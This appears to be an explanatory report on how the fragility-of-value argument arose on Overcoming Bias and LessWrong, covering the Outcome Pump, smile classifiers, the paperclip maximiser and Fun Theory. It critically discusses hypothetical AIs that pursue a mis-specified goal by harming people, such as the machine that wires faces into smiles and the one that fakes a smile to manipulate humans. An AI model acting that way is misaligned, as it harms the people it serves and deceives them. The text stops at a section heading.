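# Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the argument that human values are fragile: what was argued, and whether it has a place of origin

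## What were Overcoming Bias and LessWrong?

Overcoming Bias is a blog about errors of judgement that the economist Robin Hanson and other writers opened in November 2006. LessWrong is a community site that split off from it in early 2009 under Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who had written a large share of the older blog's posts. Between November 2007 and January 2009, Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias that what humans care about has no short description and does not reduce to one principle such as happiness. This claim is called the complexity of value. He then argued for the fragility of value, the claim that a goal system that gets most of human value right but omits certain parts of it can produce a future of almost no worth. He was worried about the goal systems of future machines powerful enough to shape everything that came after them.

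### The people and the institutions

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University in Virginia. In August 2005, newly tenured, he asked friends, family and associates which of ten projects he should take up next, and 56 of them answered. Econlib (2005) reported that, under all four ways of weighting the answers, a book on disagreement came slightly ahead of a book on idea futures, which are markets where people bet on whether a claim will turn out true. The blog he started fifteen months later dealt with the related problem of why people keep mistaken beliefs while feeling sure they have already allowed for their own biases.

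Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit concerned with how to make smarter-than-human machines safe. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the institute to July 2000, and it was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the AI Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had lost patience with the reasoning of people on an earlier mailing list and had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he decided to teach clear thinking first so that others could join the research. Several people edited that account years later, so it is weak evidence of his motives, but it fits the posts, which alternate between human bias and machine minds.

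The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024, studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers to them. FHI sponsored Overcoming Bias, and its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wrote for the blog from its second day.

### From one blog to two

Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006 with a post called "How To Join". In the blog's statement of purpose, Hanson proposed that people spend a little less effort on each particular topic and a little more on the general problem of being less biased. Anyone could comment, but to become an author, a reader had to send Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay on the subject. LessWrong's early "About" page lists him as chief editor. Yudkowsky's first post, on training the mind like a muscle, followed on 22 November. The next day, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases*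 (2006) introduced Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and two others as transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to change the human condition. Readers who came for the psychology of overconfidence were therefore likely to read about the far future as well.

An early snapshot of the blog lists 21 contributors, several of them academic economists and philosophers, but according to Overcoming Bias' *About*, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* lists 24 posts for November 2006, of which Hanson wrote twelve and Yudkowsky three. By December 2007, only eight people, including Bostrom, had written ten or more posts.

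Yudkowsky's share grew from August 2007, when he began to post every day. He explained in *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his website, that he suspected he would write faster if he forced himself to publish daily, and he judged the experiment a great success. In *Misc Meta*, Yudkowsky (2007) counted 40,965 words of posts for November 2007, or nearly 1,400 a day, excluding his comments. He reckoned that if he could sustain this rate, it would come close to a professional author's even if he kept only a third of the words. He was still posting about once a day at the end. The archive at GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has fifty posts by him for the 47 days from 10 January to 25 February 2009, though a few are only collections of quotations or short notices.

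A post written in a day has to be fairly short, so a long argument had to run across many posts. Yudkowsky called such a run a "sequence". EA Forum's *LessWrong* defines the term as a thematic collection of posts for reading in a specific order, and later posts linked back to earlier ones they relied on. In *Penguicon & Blook* he planned to finish the important material on rationality in month-long sequences, perhaps add some on transhumanist themes, and be done by August 2008, but he took longer. The linked posts, mostly from 2006 to 2009, became known as the Sequences and were published as a book, *Rationality*, in 2015. In its preface, Yudkowsky listed the poor organisation of the material among his largest mistakes, one that Rob Bensinger had tried to repair by reordering the posts. The disorder makes the argument about values harder to judge, because a newcomer who opens a later post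 finds a conclusion whose supporting steps are scattered across posts from the preceding months.

Posting every day also wore the bloggers out. In November 2008, Yudkowsky (2008) told readers in *Whither OB* that Hanson would soon post less and that he himself would stop posting daily. The blog was then getting more than a quarter of a million page views a month. He saw three options: find about seven people who could each write one good post a week, turn the blog into a community site where readers voted on one another's posts, or close it and keep the archive online. The blog's most popular post so far had come from a reader, Kai Chang, which was a reason to choose the community site. Yudkowsky favoured keeping the old blog, with fewer posts, alongside a new and more open one. Before any such change, in the last weeks of 2008, he and Hanson argued on the blog about AI that improves itself,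 and MIRI later turned the exchange into an e-book.

LessWrong opened in stages. Yudkowsky's description of the new site is dated 23 February 2009. A test version was live by 26 February, but it had none of the old posts, and only administrators could post. On 5 March, Yudkowsky (2009) announced in *Posting now enabled* that any user with at least 20 points of "karma", the running total of votes on what that user had written, could now post. Accounts of the founding therefore differ by a few days. LessWrong's own page dates the site from February 2009, while EA Forum puts the founding in early March.

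In his progress report of April 2009, *Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky reported that the site had 113 articles, 100 of them posted since 5 March, and 12,428 comments. He concluded that the old procedure for submitting posts to Overcoming Bias had put off far more people than he had realised.

Yudkowsky also moved his old posts to LessWrong as what he called seed content, and arranged for the old web addresses to forward to the new ones. The date of the move is hard to determine. The 113 articles he counted in April 2009 cannot have included his several hundred earlier posts, so either he had not yet moved them or he left them out.

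For a while, each site showed the other's five most recent posts in its sidebar, according to *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, and Hanson wrote for both. Overcoming Bias then became Hanson's personal blog, apart from a period in 2012 and 2013 when Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman joined him. LessWrong grew, declined after about 2013 as its best-known writers left for other projects, and relaunched on new software in late 2017.

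"Value is Fragile", the post that gives the fragility argument its name, first appeared on Overcoming Bias on 29 January 2009, exactly four weeks before the test version of LessWrong was live. The earlier posts on complex values that it builds on also first appeared on Overcoming Bias. Links to "Value is Fragile" now lead to LessWrong, so people who cite it as a LessWrong argument are naming the site where they read it rather than the one where it was first published. The page shows a date from before LessWrong existed, but the score beside the title was added later, since voting came in with the new site.

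### The vocabulary of the posts

The posts take a few terms from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Yudkowsky (2007) introduced them in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with the example of someone who must decide whether to give penicillin to a sister with deadly pneumonia.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. In this case there are two outcomes, and the function gives 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. Actions do not have utilities. They have expected utilities, which one works out by taking every outcome that might follow the action, multiplying its utility by its probability given that action, and adding up the results:

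EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O

Suppose the sister has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has one of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest figure, so it gives the drug. Yudkowsky wanted a model simple enough to separate some ideas that get confused in ordinary language. He did not offer it as a practical design for a mind. If each "action" stands for a whole plan, the number of plans grows exponentially with their length, and no real decision-maker could compare them all.

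One of these is the difference between caring about the world and caring about one's own state of mind. If a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, a cynic may say that she really acted for herself, because of the importance she attached to her choice. Yudkowsky answered that the cynic has confused the expected utility of an action with the utility of an outcome. The mother made her decision in her head, but her goal was a future in which her son was alive. Someone who cared only about her own state of mind would be indifferent between that future and one in which she falsely believed he was alive.

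The model also separates terminal values, which are things wanted for their own sake, from instrumental values, which are things wanted because they lead to something else. Here the sister's life is a terminal value and the penicillin is an instrumental one. The difference shows when the facts change. If penicillin were going to kill her, her brother would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. Yudkowsky also gives the everyday example of a trip to the supermarket for chocolate. You want your car keys because you want to drive, and you want to drive because the chocolate is at the supermarket. If the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, you put the keys down because you no longer have a reason to want them.

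People lose track of this distinction in abstract arguments, partly because English uses the word "want" for both. Two people who argue over gun control may share the terminal value of saving lives and disagree only about what a ban would do, yet each thinks the other is a monster. Yudkowsky thought the confusion also had a deeper cause than language. In his account, people have no list of their terminal values to consult and can work them out only by asking themselves what they would choose in one dilemma after another, which leaves plenty of room for error. If he was right, anyone who hopes to program human values into a machine will first have trouble identifying what those values are.

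The last term is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined powerful AI whose utility function counts only paperclips. Suppose it is in charge of the sickroom. If the sister works in a paperclip factory and would make another 1,000 clips once she was well, penicillin has an expected utility of 900 against 300 for doing nothing, and the machine gives her the drug as promptly as her brother would. If it then finds that it can get 2,000 clips for certain by melting down her bed and the medical equipment, it does so and she dies. Her life has only instrumental value to the machine, which sacrifices it for more paperclips without malice or miscalculation. More intelligence would improve the machine's estimates and plans, but nothing in the model would make it replace its utility function with her brother's.

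Yudkowsky worried that a machine with a rough copy of human values, most of them right, might still produce a future not much better than a paperclip maximiser would, a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. This report examines whether that is a good argument, and whether it has a place of origin, given that it came out post by post on a group blog with an editor in Virginia and a sponsor in Oxford.

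## Why did the 2007 posts say that human values are complex?

The argument about complex values began as preparation for a single post. Yudkowsky had planned to publish "Fake Utility Functions" on 1 November 2007. It was to be about the idea that one simple goal could safely govern a superintelligent machine, but he decided that his readers needed some background first. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions* he admitted that the background had taken slightly more than an extra month, and he put off the planned post until the next day because this one was already long.

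Three of the preparatory posts matter most here. GreaterWrong's archive dates "Thou Art Godshatter" to 13 November, "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)" to 22 November and "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" to 24 November. These dates are in universal time, and in the United States the last two each came out the evening before the listed date. "Fake Utility Functions" finally followed on 6 December.

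### Many desires from one process

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why people do not care about the one thing that natural selection favours. That thing is inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success at passing on copies of its genes, including the copies that its relatives pass on. Nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. People feel no instinctive disgust at condoms, and sex gives pleasure whether or not it could lead to a child.

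Yudkowsky's explanation was that natural selection works by results and does not plan. A gene for liking sweet food spreads if animals with that liking leave more offspring, even if they have no concept of offspring. Over many generations, this process left humans with many separate likings. Each once tended to go along with reproduction, and people still have them where that connection has broken. Yudkowsky used the word "godshatter" for the result of evolution's single criterion breaking into "a thousand shards of desire", among which he counted tastes for novelty, elegance and challenge.

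This post gives a reason to expect human values to be complicated, since a process with a very simple criterion can produce a complicated result. But explaining how desires arose does not settle how they are related now. Someone who believes that only happiness matters can accept the evolutionary explanation and reply that our many desires are all ways of getting pleasure.

"Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)" rejects that reply. Yudkowsky held that people value other things for their own sake, as well as happiness. His example from a week earlier, of the mother who dies saving her son from a truck, supports this view. If she would turn down a comforting illusion that her son was safe, then she cares about something besides her own happiness.

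A defender of happiness can answer that people are often wrong about what they value, and that someone who refuses the illusion may just be following a habit that usually serves them well. People's choices alone cannot refute this, because the defender may be talking about what people ought to value. But Yudkowsky wanted to build a machine that acts on what people do care about, and choices are better evidence of that, so the reply is fairly weak for his purposes.

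### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that asking a powerful machine for one specific thing is not a reliable way to get a good result, because human values have many parts. He made the argument with a story about a device called the Outcome Pump.

The pump is a mindless device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you connect it to a coin, set it to reset until the coin lands heads, and toss the coin, you will see heads. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if the specified outcome is too unlikely, the pump suffers a mechanical failure before that outcome happens.

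You can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. In Yudkowsky's example, reset probabilities of 99% for heads and 1% for tails turn even odds into odds of 99 to 1 for tails. The arithmetic is simple. You only ever experience a future that the pump did not reset, so each outcome counts in proportion to its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of escaping a reset:

new odds of A against B = ordinary odds of A against B × (1 − reset probability of A) / (1 − reset probability of B)

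For tails against heads this gives 1 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 99.

To get as much of something as possible, you set a lower reset probability for larger amounts. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that spits out money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. A $10 future has a one in a hundred million chance of avoiding a reset, and a $100 future has a one in ten million chance, which is ten times as high.

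Now your elderly mother is inside a burning building. You are in a wheelchair, nobody can hear you shout, and you have an Outcome Pump in your pocket. It does not take instructions in English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software. You hold up a photograph of your mother's head and shoulders, use the software to pick out the rest of her body, and make the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. When you press Enter, the gas main explodes and hurls her shattered body into the air, rapidly increasing her distance from the centre of the building.

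The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. If the user presses it, the pump almost certainly resets, which is supposed to steer it away from outcomes the user would hate. As you reach for the button, a flaming beam falls and crushes you. The designers had used button presses as a proxy for regret, so the button doesn't protect against outcomes that kill the user before they can press it.

Suppose you try to repair the wish by adding a near-certain reset for any future in which the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. Your mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then imagined a longer wording in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, an online attempt to write wishes without loopholes. It asks for your mother to be outside the building, but not by exploding the building, crumbling its walls until it has no boundaries, or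 having a rescue worker carry out her body after the fire. You have to think of each bad way of getting her out before you can add a clause to exclude it.

People miss these routes because they would never take them. A neighbour who heard your request might help or pretend not to hear, but would not think of blowing up the house. Yudkowsky also cited some early biologists who expected that selecting groups for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females, because cannibals leave more offspring than animals that hold back. This is the only experimental evidence in the post, and it supports the claim that people overlook solutions they find repugnant, but has no bearing on how complicated human values are.

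Yudkowsky listed what you want when you wish for your mother to be saved from a fire. You want her alive and unburned, and you would rather have a fireman lead her out than have a giant purple monster seize her, though you would prefer the monster to the fire. If a wormhole dropped her on a desert island, she would be alive but cut off from everyone she knows. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would prefer that it live. You would not sacrifice another person for her, though you might be less sure if that person were a convicted murderer, or a murderer who dies trying to save her. Yudkowsky also asked whether her life would be worth the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether your answer would change if she had a terminal illness and eighteen months left to live.

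Any of these preferences might matter, depending on how the pump brings about the result, and you cannot tell in advance which will. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

### Would a milder setting have brought the firemen?

One commenter on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* thought this conclusion was wrong. They argued that firemen bring people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out, so the pump should produce an explosion only if its setting strongly favours one.

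By the formula above, if rescue starts out 10,000 times as likely as an explosion, the explosion becomes the more likely result only when the setting favours it by more than 10,000 to 1. With the 99 to 1 setting from the coin example, rescue would still be about 101 times as likely as an explosion.

The table works through the case with invented starting chances. The mild setting, which the reader proposed, never resets if your mother is more than 100 metres from the building after twenty minutes, and otherwise has a 99.9% chance of resetting. The steep setting favours distance much more strongly. It keeps every future with an explosion, one in a million of those with a rescue, and one in a billion of those in which she never gets out.

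| What happens | Ordinary chance | Mild setting | Steep setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 89.999% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Firemen rescue her | 10% | 99.1% | 1% |
| An explosion throws her clear | 0.001% | 0.01% | 99% |

With the mild setting, the pump does what its owner wanted, although the wish doesn't mention her life or health. The reader also gave an example of a bad setting, which requires her to be 100 metres away within five seconds and resets 99.9999% of the futures in which she is not. No fireman can do that, so only strange events can satisfy it. The reader concluded that only wishes for something very improbable are dangerous, and compared the pump to a quantilizer, a later proposal for an AI that picks at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions instead of searching for the single best one.

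Other readers questioned the starting odds. The figure of 10,000 comes from human experience of fires, whereas the pump depends on which physical accidents are likely in the next few minutes. If the firemen have not left the station, getting them there in time may take an enormous coincidence, while a little extra heat in the right place could set off the gas. Someone else replied that small disturbances in the firemen's brains, or in the pump's own sensors, might be even more likely. They did not settle the question, and probably could not have, because the device is imaginary.

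A more serious limit to the objection is that people most need an Outcome Pump when the ordinary way of getting what they want is unlikely to work. Suppose the chance of a rescue is one in ten million and the chance of an explosion is one in a hundred thousand. The mild setting doesn't change their relative odds, so the explosion remains a hundred times more likely. A mild setting is safe only if a good outcome was already the most likely way for the wish to come true.

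So the reader was right about the device. Yudkowsky's description of it does not imply that "no wish is safe", and some short wishes would work well. His conclusion is better supported for a machine that maximizes whatever it aims at, because such a machine will choose a rare, extreme success over a common, moderate one. The wish in the story calls for this kind of maximizing, since it rewards distance without limit.

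A second group of objections concerned the wording. One reader suggested adding conditions, such as that your mother is uninjured, of sound mind and not moving fast. Enough of these would make good outcomes much more likely than bad ones. Such conditions do more than a list of forbidden events, because "uninjured" rules out both the explosion and the fall from the window, along with many accidents that nobody has thought of. For a single rescue, a short list of conditions combined with a mild setting may be quite safe. Yudkowsky was more worried about wishes with longer or wider effects, which involve more of a person's values.

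Another proposal was to have the pump reset unless you typed in a long password, which you would do only when you were satisfied with the result. You might still type it because of a peculiar kind of stroke, or because someone was holding a gun to your head. But the instruction is short, and it draws on all of your values without describing any of them.

### How long is the shortest description?

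Yudkowsky described the size of a morality in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A string of a million zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is likely to be much shorter than the record itself. The exact length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, however long the string is.

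In this case the program has to reproduce all the judgements that one person would make. Brains are finite, so some finite program would do it. But Yudkowsky wrote that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small." He only asserted the claim about size. Nobody has measured the length of the shortest such program or has a method for measuring it exactly, since no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A working program would set an upper limit, but showing that no shorter program exists is much harder.

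The failed patches are weaker evidence of a long program than they seem. Yudkowsky compared them to "Artificial Addition", his post of 20 November, in which programmers try to give a machine arithmetic by entering one sum after another. He also compared them to programming a chess machine with a separate move for every possible position. The list of true sums never ends, yet a few lines of code can add any two numbers, and the rules of chess fit on a page. A short rule might therefore generate everything in an endless list of patches. The patches do show that someone without the rule cannot make up for it with a list.

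Yudkowsky's argument that the rule for human values is itself long depends on the earlier posts. Evolution seems to have given people many separate desires, and two well-known candidates for a short rule, happiness and reproductive fitness, do not match what people choose. This makes a long description likely but does not rule out every short rule. The questions about the dog and the Bach fugue do not rule one out either, because a few principles applied to many different facts can also give varied answers.

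The claim that values are complex also has two parts, that people value many separate things and that a program specifying those values would have to be long. Either could be true without the other. A person might value ten things that are all easy to define, so the program would be short. Or a person might value only happiness, but defining happiness precisely enough for a machine might take millions of bits. The posts on evolution and happiness mostly support the first part. Older philosophers had also argued that values are plural, but Yudkowsky's further claim about length needs its own support.

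He gave some rough figures much later, in a comment under the post. He guessed a few tens of thousands of bits and used 13,333 as a stand-in, but he thought any number between a hundred and a billion would leave people with approximately the same problem. A file of 13,333 bits holds about 1,700 characters of plain text, which is less than a page, and a billion bits is 125 megabytes. So something "not small" can still be short enough to write down, but it is too big to get right by luck, since the number of different strings of 13,333 bits has more than 4,000 digits.

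The length also depends on what the machine already contains. If it has a detailed model of a person, a short instruction that refers to the model could be enough, much as the password refers to the user's own judgement. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that you could safely tell one kind of genie to do what you should wish for. That instruction can be short because the genie already has all of your standards of judgement.

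Some readers doubted that people have a definite set of judgements to describe, since their answers may depend on the order of the questions or on what they have recently learned. Another reader replied with a good example. Suppose you wish for a long life, and the genie must choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. You may have no settled preference, but then you will not much mind if the genie chooses wrongly. You would clearly mind if it turned you into a fungal colony. The example supports Yudkowsky, because it shows that people can have real preferences in clear cases even if they have none in close ones. It also counts against his demand for an entire morality, since a description that got the clear cases right and ignored the close ones could be shorter and still good enough for most purposes.

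### One Great Moral Principle

By 6 December, Yudkowsky expected the post he had been preparing, *Fake Utility Functions*, to come as an anticlimax. *Fake Utility Functions* opens by describing people who believe they have discovered the "One Great Moral Principle" from which all other values follow. Yudkowsky wrote that he met many such people, and that those he met claimed to know the amazingly simple utility function that was all anyone needed to program into an artificial superintelligence.

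*SEQ RERUN: Fake Utility Functions*, part of a series in which LessWrong readers revisited the old posts, summarises the mistake as using the principle to justify acts that people already favour for other reasons. Someone who holds that only happiness matters may defend schools because education makes people happier. A machine with that single goal would compare every way of producing happiness, including drugs, and there is no particular reason to think that schools would come out best. The person's other values had narrowed the choice before they applied the principle, and the machine does not have those values.

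This is the same error as the wish for distance in the burning building, on the scale of a whole moral theory. The argument works only against people who would be horrified by what the machine chose. Someone who accepts the result, drugs included, has no hidden values for the argument to expose. Yudkowsky seems to have thought such people were rare, which is plausible, though the posts include no survey or other count. The book version of the posts, as listed in Read the Sequences' *Fake Preferences*, groups this post with the one on happiness under failed attempts at theories of value.

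### The preface of May 2024

More than sixteen years later, Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* because people were citing the post as proof that he and MIRI had once expected it to be very hard to get a superintelligence to understand or predict human values. He called this obviously false. The post's example doesn't involve an AI, and he would have used one if he had been writing about what AIs cannot do. The post is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for what people would have to get a superintelligence to want, not for what it could understand.

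In the formula for expected utility, an agent's probabilities represent its understanding of the world and its utility function represents its values, so a cleverer paperclip maximiser would still want only paperclips. Yudkowsky argued that the bits describing human values have to get into the utility function. He wrote the preface in response to a dispute over whether language models, which follow many everyday requests sensibly, had proved his earlier views wrong.

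The 2007 wording mostly supports him. The pump understands nothing, so the disaster cannot come from a failure to understand, and Yudkowsky wrote that a safe genie must share its user's values. But he also wrote about increasingly intelligent genies, and when a reader objected at the time that engineers would make such a device safe as they developed it, he replied that trial and error would fail once the genie had become more powerful than its makers. So readers had good reason to take the story as a parable about AI, even though the machine in it has no intelligence. The copy of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* on the site Read the Sequences, which gives the book text, does not include the preface.

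## How did the argument move from complex values to fragile ones?

Complicated things are not always fragile. A digital photograph takes millions of bits to describe, yet you could blank out one pixel in twenty and still recognise the person in it. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines fragility by comparison with a phone number, which has only ten digits, but if you get nine of them right you reach a stranger, not someone who is 90% like your friend. The 2007 posts gave reasons to think human values are complicated, but a machine with 90% of them might still produce a future that, like the damaged photograph, was flawed but acceptable, one that people would be glad to live in.

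Yudkowsky tried to rule this out in posts from July 2008 to January 2009. He argued that intelligence alone would not lead a mind to share human values, and that a machine could easily learn the wrong lesson from examples of them. He then named a few values and argued that losing any one of them would leave the future nearly worthless.

### Why other minds would not share human values

*The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, from July 2008, is a dialogue about how natural selection, a mindless process, produced creatures capable of love. One speaker keeps marvelling at this while the other explains it. Mothers love their children because the children carry their genes. Friendship between unrelated people benefits them when they meet again and can return favours. Gandhi is the hardest case, since he tried to serve everyone whether or not they served him. The explanation is that humans evolved to argue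 about what should be done, and an argument that draws on fairness, empathy and a liking for simple rules can lead to the principle that you should not hurt people.

The amazed speaker then asks why a process as ugly as evolution produced things as important as beauty and altruism. The other replies that they seem important only to the minds that evolution produced. Nothing in the sound waves of a Bach fugue marks them as beautiful, and the measure of their beauty is found only in a human brain. Defending altruism from first principles doesn't help, because the defence appeals to other human values, which a mind without human feelings would not share either.

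In "Thou Art Godshatter", Yudkowsky had used evolution to explain why people have many values. Here he used it to argue that nothing outside human minds would restore those values if they were lost. Someone who thinks moral truths exist independently of us, and that any intelligent mind would discover them, will disagree. The dialogue's answer is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection for reproduction had given people feelings that matched such truths. The person who disagrees could reply that people found moral truths by reasoning, as they found mathematical truths that were of no use to their ancestors, but would still have to show that a machine that knew these truths would act on them.

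### The machine that learned to recognise smiles

People might be able to teach a machine their values by showing it examples. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed building simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what these machines had learned as the basic motive of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would be better than people at recognising expressions, and that smiley faces would certainly not fool it.

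Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, posted on 24 August 2008, answered that telling two things apart is much easier than sorting them as someone else would want. He told a story about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly classified all of the 100 other photographs they had kept back as a test, but when the Pentagon ran its own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky had never found an original source for the story and said that it might not be true, so it is an illustration of the problem and not evidence for it.

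He also gave a small example of his own. A machine's training data consist of three smiles labelled as positive and eight other things, including frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled as negative. The machine must then classify eleven new things, among them a human smile, two galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. The training data don't determine the label of any new thing, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to classify them that are consistent with the data. One counts only the human smile as positive, and another also counts the molecular smiley faces.

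With real images the numbers are far larger. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept either includes or excludes each picture, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining concepts, and no realistic training set could reduce their number to anywhere near one.

What the machine learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others. Hibbard rejected the molecular face because it was not what he wanted the machine to make. But someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, though she is only paint. People draw the boundary of "smile" to suit their purposes, so a machine needs some grasp of those purposes to draw it in the same place.

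New technology can also raise questions that no earlier example covers. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. A machine could not learn what to do in her case from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so whatever matters morally about it would not affect how anyone labeled the pictures.

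A machine with exactly the right concept of a smile could still be disastrous, because smiles are only a proxy for happiness. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Yudkowsky expected that once it was powerful enough, it would tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies. Hibbard had revised his plan in 2004 so that expressions of human agreement would help to define happiness. Yudkowsky thought this would only lead the machine to mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

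His counting argument shows that a machine needs a suitable inductive bias, but not that it will lack one. That depends on how people build and train it. Just as many concepts fit a set of cat photographs, yet children learn what a cat is from a few examples, because they generalise in much the same way as the adults who teach them. Yudkowsky called the problem solvable, though not by patching.

### Which values matter most

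In December 2008 Yudkowsky turned to what a good future would contain, a subject he called Fun Theory. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* defines it as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. George Orwell and others had complained that nobody could describe a utopia where people would want to live, and Yudkowsky worried that this would discourage people from working towards one.

Yudkowsky condensed the posts into *31 Laws of Fun*. According to these laws, life should contain novelty and real challenges, and it should get better over time, preferably in pleasantly surprising ways. People should make their own plans and not be pawns of more powerful beings. They should not have to compete with six billion others for the same few prizes. At the end, he left it to the reader to satisfy all these requirements at once, and he admitted that he had not covered humour.

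The list is good evidence that people want many different things from the future, but it also suggests that most of these things are not fragile. The present world breaks several of the laws, and although these are real losses, they do not make life worthless. Yudkowsky himself pointed out, for example, that people already compete with billions of others and that almost none of them know their political leaders.

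*In Praise of Boredom* comes closer to claiming that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, though he called making such a list a fool's errand. He thought that losing just one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. But he also thought that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few qualities. If that is right, a mind could lack much of human value and still produce something people would care about.

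Yudkowsky used "boredom" to mean the wish not to do the same thing over and over. The wish is complicated, because people don't get bored with breathing but would get bored with playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever, even if the pixels changed colour slightly each time. He suggested that people should look for novelty at a level between basic processes such as breathing and very general activities such as thinking, which nobody needs to replace.

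Any capable agent has some reason to try new things, because it might find a better way of getting what it wants. Yudkowsky argued that this is not the same as boredom. A paperclip maximiser would look for more efficient ways to gather resources and make clips, always using the best method it had found so far. As further searching became less useful, it would search less and make more clips. People, by contrast, want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake.

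He made a similar argument about sympathy in *Sympathetic Minds*. People predict each other partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and in his account it was a short evolutionary step from there to being hurt when someone else is hurt. A machine could instead predict people by building a separate model of them. If it needed their help, it could display a smile to make them more cooperative, without feeling anything.

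### The argument of "Value is Fragile"

*Value is Fragile* came out three days after *31 Laws of Fun*, according to GreaterWrong. Yudkowsky claimed in it that the future will hold almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use when they revise their morals. He thought a full defence would take him back through 75% of his posts on Overcoming Bias, so he gave the conclusion and some examples and left out most of the steps.

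With those steps filled in from the earlier posts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People value many different things, and no short rule generates them all.
2. These values came from human evolution, and neither intelligence nor argument would lead every possible mind to adopt them.
3. A powerful goal system will shape the future by choosing whatever scores highest on its own values.
4. Such a system will produce very little of anything its values leave out, unless that thing helps it to get something else.
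5. Without detailed and reliable inheritance from human values, its values will very probably leave out at least one of a few essential things.
6. A future with almost none of one of these essential things is worth almost nothing, whatever else it contains.

Therefore, without detailed and reliable inheritance from human values, the future will very probably contain almost nothing of worth.

The first two premises are reasons for believing premise 5. The others are meant to show that a gap in the machine's values would lead to a worthless future. Yudkowsky defended premises 4 and 6 mainly by describing three minds, each with nearly all of human value but missing one part.

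### A mind without boredom

One of these minds lacks only boredom. It finds the best experience it can and repeats it until the end of time, as far into space as it can reach.

Suppose an agent has a billion steps and 1,000 options. It tries each option once and then repeats the best one for the remaining 999,999,000 steps, which is 99.9999% of the total. More options would not change the picture much. Say the supply is endless, each option has a score drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1, and the agent must decide in advance how many to try. The best of n options has an average score of n/(n + 1), so over T steps the agent can expect a total of

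n/2 + (T − n) × n/(n + 1)

This is highest when n is about √(2T), so an efficient agent spends a smaller share of its time on anything new as the future gets longer. With a billion steps, it makes about 44,700 tries and spends the other 99.9955% of its time on repetition. With a trillion steps, it makes about 1.4 million tries, which is only 0.00014% of the total.

This supports premise 4, since the agent explores for practical reasons and still produces hardly any novelty, but it does not establish premise 6. If a new experience is worth 1 and a repetition is worth nothing, the agent with 1,000 options produces a total value of 1,000, whereas a billion different experiences would have been worth a billion. If each repetition keeps a tenth of its value, the total is about 100 million, or 10% of what was possible. That would be a huge waste, but 10% of a very good future is not "almost nothing".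 Yudkowsky relied on readers to feel that endless repetition is worthless, and some of them said they were happy with a good deal of it.

### Feelings without facts, and facts without feelings

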